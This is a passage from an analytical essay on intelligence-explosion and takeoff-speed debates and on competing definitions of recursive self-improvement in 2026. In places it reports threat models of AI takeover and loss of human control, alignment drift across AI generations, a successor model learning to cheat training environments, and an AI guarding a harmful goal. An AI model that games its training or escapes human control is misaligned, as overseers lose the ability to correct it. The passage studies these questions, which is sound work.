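| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | exponential |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I/(1/I) = I² | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | infinite at year 1 |

The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress. If progress slows while effort stays the same, recalcitrance has risen. A forecast therefore needs a separate reason to expect recalcitrance to change in a particular way, and Bostrom found his in the history of computing. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people apply roughly constant effort, which he thought was about what Moore's law and better software had delivered. Each doubling then adds twice as many units of capacity as the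 one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves. Recalcitrance therefore falls in inverse proportion to capacity, or as 1/I.

In Bostrom's model, growth becomes faster than exponential once the AI adds its own effort to that of its designers. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if the AI and its designers contribute equally at the start and the designers' contribution stays constant.

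### Yampolskiy's three levels

Bostrom treated the behaviour of recalcitrance as a question about the world. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy came close to settling it by definition. He divided self-changing software into three levels:

1. Self-modifying software rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection.
2. Self-improving software gets better at its task, for example by tuning its own settings, but its basic algorithm stays much the same and the gains soon shrink. He put the optimizing compiler that compiles itself on this level, and guessed that it might gain 20% in the first round, 3% in the second and soon nothing.
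3. Recursively self-improving software gets better at getting better, and can replace its whole algorithm several times over. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

The first distinction is useful because a headline about an AI that "rewrites its own code" might describe any of the three. He also did not count growth that merely uses more resources, such as buying more memory, as recursive improvement, though engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify.

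The third level, recursive self-improvement, is harder to apply. Yampolskiy wrote that a true example of it is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns" and would make larger and larger improvements. Researchers who saw a system rewriting itself would have to wait to find out whether it qualified, because if its progress slowed in the tenth round, it would belong on the second level. On this definition, the claim that recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion is almost a tautology, and the dispute is over whether any software could qualify. Yampolskiy thought it unproven that any could.

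Yampolskiy also questioned the word "self", because if most of the code changes from one version to the next, it is unclear what has survived to be improved. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", since such a system is trying to build a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This brings the term closer to Good's earlier idea of a machine that designs its successor. Yampolskiy called self-improvement "direct" when the system makes every change itself and "indirect" when, for example, people and AI work together. But he thought that people using ever better software tools to write AI did not yet amount to self-improvement, because the people stayed the same.

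The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that machines might surpass people without any runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that he had considered similar arguments in 2015 and still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Every version of the argument so far depends on a scale of intelligence. Chalmers admitted that AI+ and AI++ make no sense unless intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and he assumed a measure that gives every system a value. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could devise a measure that was not distorted by their focus on themselves. Chalmers replied that even a distorted measure would capture something people care about. Yampolskiy saw a more practical difficulty in that an update to a general-purpose system may make it better in one area and worse in another, so it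 can be unclear whether the system has improved.

Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he rejected the predicted growth in intelligence. The question of what intelligence is still came up when he examined Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

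Thorstad pointed out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He also objected that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Chalmers had said that the argument would work just as well with another term in place of "intelligence", but "design ability" does not save the example. The machines Turing designed could not obviously design anything, and it is odd to call the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person small.

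Thorstad could make this criticism because Chalmers had written the premise down. Good's "unquestionably" gave critics nothing so definite to examine.

### Do returns diminish?

Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. The first was that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Growth that looks explosive can also level off. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

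Thorstad's second reason was that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

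The third reason was bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. The fourth was that chips run into limits set by heat, cost and the size of atoms. These two reasons are strong arguments against endless growth but weaker ones against a single large jump, because a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would matter a great deal even if no further speedup followed.

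The fifth reason was that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

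But linear gains are hard to interpret without looking at the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply measures that show exponential improvement and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. He had agreed to set aside the question of whether chess odds are a plausible measure of intelligence.

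The same difficulty affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, which objected that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Economists estimate that keeping transistor counts doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had been rising. But if the unit of capability is one transistor, recalcitrance had been falling. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the count by about three million, so each extra transistor took about 1/165,000 as much research at the end as at the start. Putting these numbers into Bostrom's formula lowers p only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives explosive growth.

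Thorstad's conclusion does follow if intelligence rises by one equal step each time the transistor count doubles. Each step then took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and Bostrom's historical case for falling recalcitrance fails. The argument depends much more on the fifth reason, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware, than on the growing amount of research needed. Bostrom's terms make this easy to see, but they don't determine which scale for intelligence is right.

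Some replies to Thorstad defend a smaller claim. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but defends the idea that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's definition requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take the hypothesis to be that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Both sides could be right, because they use the same name for different claims.

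Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also use data to defend strong growth. One of their inputs is r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the research effort behind it doubles. If AI supplies that effort, and the effort grows in step with the software's efficiency, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. For programs that solve linear programming problems, a standard type of optimization problem, the 90% range they cite is 0.82 to 2.42, which includes both outcomes.

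The same reader questioned whether research effort would grow in step with software. Doubling computing power can double the number of AI researchers, but they would all be copies with the same blind spots, and a company of them would be "a literal groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini answered that copies can retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for the first few copies but not for thousands. If doubling the number of copies less than doubles the effort, r has to be well above 1 before progress accelerates. Data on past software cannot show how much effort copies would add, because people wrote all of that software.

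## How fast is a "fast takeoff"?

People who agree that AI would speed up AI research can still disagree about whether the process would take a weekend or twenty years. Writers on AI usually express this disagreement by calling a takeoff "hard" or "soft", or "fast" or "slow". Since 2018, "slow takeoff" has often meant something other than a takeoff that takes a long time, although both pairs of terms sound like descriptions of elapsed time.

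"Hard" and "soft" takeoff are the older terms. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades. This might be because the learning algorithm demands too much of the hardware, or because the AI has to learn from events it can't speed up. An AI that designs drugs, for example, would have to wait for patients to respond. A hard takeoff, also known as foom, is abrupt. Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec preferred a soft takeoff, which they thought would be safer and easier to engineer.

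In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In the summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. A six-week takeoff falls between two classes, but a bigger problem is deciding when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts calls the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred "generally ambiguous". Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose an AI matches the average office worker in January 2030, matches the best scientists in January 2033, and three days later surpasses all of them combined. The takeoff is moderate if "human-level" means matching the office worker, but fast if it means matching the scientists.

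### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that needs no definition of intelligence. It uses world output, the total value of the goods and services that the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, takeoff is fast.

An economy must grow 18.9% a year to double in four years, whereas growth today is roughly 3%. The table shows two imaginary economies that both start at 100 and double in year five.

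| End of year | 18.9% growth, then a doubling | 3% growth, then a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.9 | 103.0 |
| 2 | 141.4 | 106.1 |
| 3 | 168.2 | 109.3 |
| 4 | 200.0 | 112.6 |
| 5 | 400.0 | 225.1 |

The first economy has a slow takeoff because its output doubles over years one to four. The second has a fast takeoff even though its output more than doubles over years two to five, because that period ends at the same time as the one-year doubling, which is too late to count.

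After four years the "slow" economy is 78% larger than the "fast" one. This illustrates Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He thought a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would be easier to build and would change the world almost as much. Superintelligence would therefore arrive after AI had already transformed the world, whereas on the fast view it would arrive in a world much like the one people were used to.

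If the five years in the table ran from human-level AI to superintelligence, Bostrom would call both takeoffs moderate. Christiano also uses "fast" and "slow" to describe where the change happens, which had been the main point of disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. His essay introduces a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm.

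### The economists' thresholds

Economists were meanwhile setting their own thresholds. Cunningham lists several, including Nordhaus's 20% a year for a "Singularity" and Tom Davidson's 2021 definition of "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. Both economies in the table first cross both thresholds in year five, so neither threshold distinguishes what Christiano calls slow from what he calls fast. An economy growing by 25% a year would meet Nordhaus's threshold but not Davidson's.

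Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a similar figure in 2024, but they call growth explosive only when world output exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 75 and it recovered to 100 the next year, the 33% growth would pass Davidson's threshold but not theirs, because the world would be no richer than before the disaster.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead classified growth explosions by the shape of the curve. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the growth equation when p is above 1. A Type I explosion can be gradual. If growth started at 3% and rose by one percentage point a year, it would take 17 years to reach 20% and 97 years to reach 100%. Steady growth of 35% a year is explosive by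 Davidson's 2021 definition but belongs to neither type, because the rate isn't rising.

Davidson later changed his definition. In a 2026 paper with three economists, he defined explosive growth as superexponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Growth that climbs from 3% to 4% to 5% would count under this definition, but steady growth of 35% would not. Under his 2021 definition, the reverse would have been true.

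A threshold at least lets economists look for early signs. Nordhaus looked for them, and according to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*, the two indicators moving toward a singularity implied that growth would not pass 20% for a century or more. Hanson noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible.

### Complaints about "slow"

Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, weakly expects a "slow" takeoff to finish at an earlier date than a "fast" one, other things being equal. AI systems would help to build better ones throughout a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast takeoff they would hardly help until near the end. This might not hold if somebody stumbled early on a single insight that made the gradual route unnecessary. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* asks people to stop using the term because most would take it to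 mean a long wait, as Raemon himself did for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson dislikes the terms too, partly because a slow takeoff can be fast.

Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude they had plenty of time. He suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but thought they had too many syllables to catch on. One reader said "fast" had always meant a steep curve to him, and suggested describing takeoff as rapid or gradual and its onset as soon or late. This would separate the speed of takeoff from its timing, which "slow" conflates.

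None of the replacement terms specifies what is supposed to be smooth. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. People who mean one are often understood to mean the other. In the comments on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one reader had assumed that takeoff referred to capability until another quoted Christiano's test. The first reader then wondered whether there was a word for what he had meant.

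Smooth progress in AI can produce a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while contributing too little to show up in world output. A commenter replied with a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. Suppose human output also grows by 3% a year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI and human output are roughly equal. Total output has grown by a factor of about 2.2 over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, which is still a smooth exponential, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has grown by just 26% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

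### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long commentary on Christiano's essay and then argued with him about it in an online chat. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* labels their positions "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", so by then "hard" and "soft" described the same dispute as "fast" and "slow". Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) each spend much of the chat working out what the other means.

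Yudkowsky called it "disingenuous" to say that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's big effects to come later. He was counting from today, while Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence. Both statements can be true, so this disagreement is about wording and not about AI itself.

They had more trouble with Christiano's idea of an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. Yudkowsky asked whether the journal editors who approve papers would also have to work twice as fast. Christiano meant the output of the whole field, including bottlenecks. Yudkowsky then doubted that anyone could measure AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would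 be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what would happen to world output. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was happy to argue that output would not double in four years before it first doubled in one, if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. His reason had as much to do with governments as with AI. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but it took years to get permission to sell it. He imagined a company whose technology could also drive a car, but which ended the world a few years before the car would have been approved. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that it was improbable that every country would refuse to build them.

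This makes the test a poor measure of their deeper disagreement. If regulators kept most AI products off the market while AI improved steadily for ten years, output might never double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky would win on the test even though AI had progressed as gradually as Christiano expected.

The deeper disagreement was about what would come before a fast takeoff. Christiano argued that before any system could foom in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. He also expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI, which would leave few easy gains for anyone to find alone. He thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. Yudkowsky thought the decisive prototype could come from a neglected corner of a rich field, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did when most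 transport spending went elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the difference between chimpanzees and people. Fairly few genetic changes produced a species that can build nuclear plants, so he concluded that small design changes can have enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would find such a change early, while their systems were still weak. This is a good reason to doubt the analogy, but it doesn't show that useful abilities must arrive gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, calculates that if evolution and AI research moved in proportion, the seven million years from chimpanzees to people would correspond to about one year of AI research. Alexander called the comparison "very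 very unlikely and forced".

Christiano also argued in his essay that before any AI is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that in a nuclear chain reaction, there is a huge difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After 5,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons would have dwindled to about 7 at 0.999 and grown to about 148,000 at 1.001.

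However, even at a factor of 1.001, the number takes 693 generations to double. That happens quickly in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but it would take almost 58 years if each generation of AI took a month. Growth continues once the factor passes the threshold of 1, but its speed depends on how long a generation lasts and how far the factor is above 1. Alexander objected for a different reason. He saw no equivalent in AI of neutrons being lost, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold in some sense.

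Near the end of the chat, Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end of the world. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, as Erdil and Besiroglu's definition does. He said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound "much more like Paul's Prophecy is coming true", though his own view did not rule it out. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could win only once the world was ending, and they did not agree on a bet that night. Some months later they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander reported that bet but had not worked out how it related to takeoff.

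The labels also make the two men sound further apart than they were. Alexander learned that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. After the debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their probability for Christiano's slow scenario by about four points to 69%, almost the same as his own estimate.

### The terms in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers mostly keep the terms but choose a new starting point. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. He estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. His model's median result was three years. Because his definition depends on what AI could do,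 a ban on deploying it would not by itself stop a takeoff as he measures it, though it could under Christiano's test.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* measures takeoff from a later point, referring to "the speed of takeoff after AI R&D is automated". This leaves out any acceleration while people and AI still share the research, which is a large part of what Christiano meant by slow takeoff.

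"Timelines", the usual word for how long until advanced AI arrives, remains a separate term from takeoff speed. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, pairs "AI timelines and takeoff speeds". CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes the two and treats speed and continuity as separate features of a takeoff. But the chapter defines takeoff speed from two different starting points, first as how quickly AI becomes far more powerful than it is today, and then as what happens after transformative AI arrives.

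Public statements tend to be less precise. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that Sam Altman usually says only "slow takeoff", and guesses that he means slow and continuous. The post argues that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) comes soon. Forethought, by contrast, expects that takeoff after research is automated will probably be slower if the automation arrives as late as 2045. A listener who takes "slow" to mean "late" would miss this disagreement.

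Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, thinks that many people who now expect AGI within a few years are relaxed about it because they expect it to change little. In a post for her blog Planned Obsolescence, she adds that the people with the earliest dates often have a weaker kind of AGI in mind. They therefore measure takeoff from an earlier point, which makes it look longer even if they expect the same events as everyone else.

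Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI first has to automate the physical production behind that technology as well, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect neither, and she calls their view "no takeoff".

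Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) examines the claim that nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the sun would follow within a few years of automated AI research. It calls for more thought about what it would take to physically build them.

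## What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement" in 2026?

In a research note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two researchers at METR, write that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for feedback from what AI models can do to how AI models improve. People disagree about what else the term requires, and the note sorts their definitions into three groups:

- Any such feedback counts. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and LessWrong.
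- The feedback must be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The note lists Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects.
- The AI must be fully autonomous. The note lists Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

AI development met the first definition years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthropic said in June that "we are not there yet" on the third definition. A claim that RSI has begun may therefore be obvious or false, depending on which definition the speaker is using.

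### Do the names fit the groups?

The note lists names without quotations, and some fit their groups better than others. In March, Musk said that each of his company xAI's models "is built by the one before it", according to the Associated Press. He added that people were gradually leaving the loop and that full automation might come by the end of the year and would come no later than 2027. His remarks suit the first group because they describe feedback with people still involved, but they describe how xAI works and don't define recursive self-improvement.

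LessWrong's wiki defines RSI more strictly than the first group does, as improving "one's own ability of making self-improvements" (quoted in Lermen's essay, discussed below). A chess program that plays itself under a fixed learning rule wouldn't qualify, even though its output feeds back into its training.

Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, summarises RSI as a closed loop in which each improved AI improves itself more efficiently, leading to an intelligence explosion. He breaks this into three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and no friction builds up. Ordinary exponential growth satisfies the second assumption, since a series that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 gains 10 and then 11. Only the mention of an explosion suggests faster growth. The closed loop also brings his description close to the third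 group's, though he goes on to reject the idea.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Favaro and Clark, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". But the essay also refers to "full recursive self-improvement", and "full" would be redundant if the term always meant full autonomy. OpenAI likewise writes of "full RSI" and "rapid RSI", which implies that RSI can also be partial or slow.

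### Clark's maximalist and prosaic versions

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used more than one definition. In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter published on 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its successor on its own. Three days later Anthropic published a research agenda that mentioned signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called that much weaker process "recursive self-improvement". The June essay reserved the name for full autonomy.

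In *Import AI 460*, published on 8 June, Clark (2026) defined recursive self-improvement in two ways. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is clever enough to design its successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories' productivity begins to speed up in a way that compounds. He thought the prosaic version had started at Anthropic.

The essay Clark had just co-written describes nearly the same situation without calling it RSI. It sets out three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. The essay uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for the third, in which AI systems build their successors at a pace that depends on computing power and how efficiently they use it. Clark's prosaic RSI is the second future, so Anthropic had RSI in June 2026 by that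 definition but not by the essay's.

His main evidence for the prosaic version was that Anthropic was merging eight times as much code as before 2025. The essay concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. A large gain is also not necessarily a compounding one. Code per engineer began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026 as better models arrived. That pattern fits compounding, but it would look the same if the models had improved mainly because Anthropic bought more chips. Clark called his evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), thought Anthropic's account reflected sincere belief, along with "some marketing".

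The biggest obstacle to the maximalist version is choosing what to work on. Anthropic tested this by deliberately picking 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models can correct researchers' mistakes but seldom improve on their good decisions, so they still need the researchers.

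Clark doubts that this need will last. He thinks AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a system without radical ideas could still push the field forward, though more slowly. He admits that the evidence on AI creativity is thin.

Others have also changed Clark's forecast slightly when repeating it. Axios reported it as a prediction that a model would fully train its successor. Cunningham and colleagues quote it without the word "plausibly". If a company had a system that could build its successor but refused to let it do so, Clark's original forecast would come true and Axios's version would not.

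### Is automated AI research RSI at all?

Lermen would reject the label for most of this. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, he reserves it for the narrow 2008 sense, in which a running AI rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. He argues that current models have no special insight into their own workings. An automated researcher would curate data, tune settings and improve training environments to raise test scores, much as human researchers do, and often for a model other than itself.

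Suppose an AI doing research finds that its working memory is too small. In the narrow sense of RSI, it locates that part of itself and enlarges it. A language model might detect the same weakness but be unable to identify which of its billions of weights to change. It would have to train and test new versions, which takes longer and can go wrong, for example if the new model learns to cheat in training environments that its less capable predecessor designed. Lermen therefore thinks a fast takeoff is very likely under narrow RSI. He is less sure that automated research would lead to one, though he still expects it to speed up AI progress substantially.

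Self-understanding may matter less for speed than Lermen suggests. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The models did this by rewriting the code, timing it and trying again, without any insight into their own weights. Trial and error can be very quick when each test takes little time and compute and the result is a single number. Lermen's argument is stronger for changes that take a long training run to test.

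He also concludes that an AI that understood how its own preferences were encoded could take care to keep them when it rewrote itself. Automated researchers, by contrast, would face the same alignment problem that people face now, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. Clark similarly calculates that if an alignment technique has a 99.9% chance of working in each generation, the chance that it has worked every time is 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody catches and repairs a failure.

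Preserving an AI's goals helps people only if those goals are good, because an AI could protect a harmful goal just as carefully. Lermen expects both kinds of RSI to lead, by default, to loss of human control and the end of the world, so he does not treat narrow RSI as safer. He also thinks automated researchers may eventually discover designs that AI systems can understand from the inside, which would make narrow RSI possible after all.

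### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".

Lambert describes three sources of friction. One is that AI is good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training a model lies in the last 1–3% of performance. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can fine-tune small models. Clark reports that in April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human experts had produced. Clark found this impressive, but if Lambert is right about where the difficulty lies, reaching about half the human score is only weak evidence that agents can close the remaining gap.

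Adding more agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to reach the same limit soon. Clark is more hopeful because agents already supervise other agents in widely used products.

The last source is internal politics. Lambert doubts that companies will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run their own experiments. He does not consider this a large obstacle, and a company that trusted its AI could change its mind.

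METR's first group would count lossy self-improvement as RSI, because AI is feeding back into AI development. Someone in that group could agree with Lambert about everything happening inside a laboratory and still say that RSI is under way, while Lambert would say that friction breaks RSI's assumptions.

### What 1,250 papers improve

Researchers who publish methods for self-improvement have a vocabulary problem of their own. Chen, Wang and Qu sorted the 1,250 papers in their survey along two axes. The first is what the system improves:

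| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in use (answers, memory, tools, or weights adjusted on the spot) | 393 |
| Weights, through a training phase on data or rewards the system generates | 340 |
| The evaluator that decides what counts as "better" | 318 |
| AI research itself | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic test may judge the changes while people audit the results, or the system may generate, check and apply its own changes with no human review.

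Labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" obscure these differences, so Chen, Wang and Qu propose another division. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed outside standard, as when a model practises on maths problems with known answers. "Open-ended" RSI also changes the standard or the improvement process, as if the model could rewrite the marking scheme too. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind.

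METR's three groups don't take into account the standard used to judge improvement. A fully autonomous laboratory that kept building successors that scored better on one fixed set of tests would have RSI in Anthropic's sense, but its work would still be bounded self-refinement.

The survey is less reliable as a measure of how rare open-ended RSI is. Its sample favours recent and busy topics, and one person made or corrected the classifications. About one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search was off the main topic. AI companies also publish only part of what they do, and the most advanced closed loops would probably be inside them.

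Later surveys have not settled on this usage. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (October 2026) treats RSI as a family of existing methods and traces some of them to traditional deep learning. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind RSI claims, cites at least seven surveys with "self-evolving", "self-evolution" or "self-improvement" in their titles.

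### New names

Some writers have tried to avoid the confusion by introducing new terms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced two in 2025, which Cunningham quotes in his comparison of definitions. ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", means AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A "software intelligence explosion" is a scenario in which AI systems become dramatically more capable just by finding better software. Because these terms separate a level of ability from an outcome that might follow, people can ask whether one would lead to the other, a question whose answer is often built into definitions of RSI.

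The new terms also soon came to have several meanings. In a second 2025 paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden defined ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have the thinking time of 900,000. Under the first definition, 1,000 AI workers at human speed would be enough. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in 2025, used "software intelligence explosion" to mean several years of progress made in one year through software alone, so the term described the speed of progress rather than its outcome.

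Cunningham found that many terms were never reused. One is PASTA, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 name for AI that automates all of the human work needed to speed up science. This finding depends on the 28 publications Cunningham chose. His list of shared vocabulary doesn't include "slow takeoff" or "fast takeoff", although writers on AI have argued over them for years. Terms that do spread can also change meaning, as ASARA did.

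Cunningham's table gives too late an origin for "recursive self-improvement", and some of its other dates also need correcting. It lists *Import AI 455* under 2025, but the newsletter appeared on 4 May 2026, the date that Cunningham and his co-authors give in their later paper. The error makes Clark's "no-human-involed AI R&D" look a year older than Anthropic's essay, though the two appeared only about a month apart. The table also dates two papers by economists from later versions. Aghion, Jones and Jones's paper, listed under 2019, was circulating by 2017, and Erdil and Besiroglu's, listed under 2024, first appeared in 2023.

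### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues put "recursive self-improvement" in the title of their paper but avoid it as a technical term. They define four others instead:

| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Today's outputs become tomorrow's inputs | Whether progress speeds up |
| R&D automatability | AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost | Whether companies replace the researchers |
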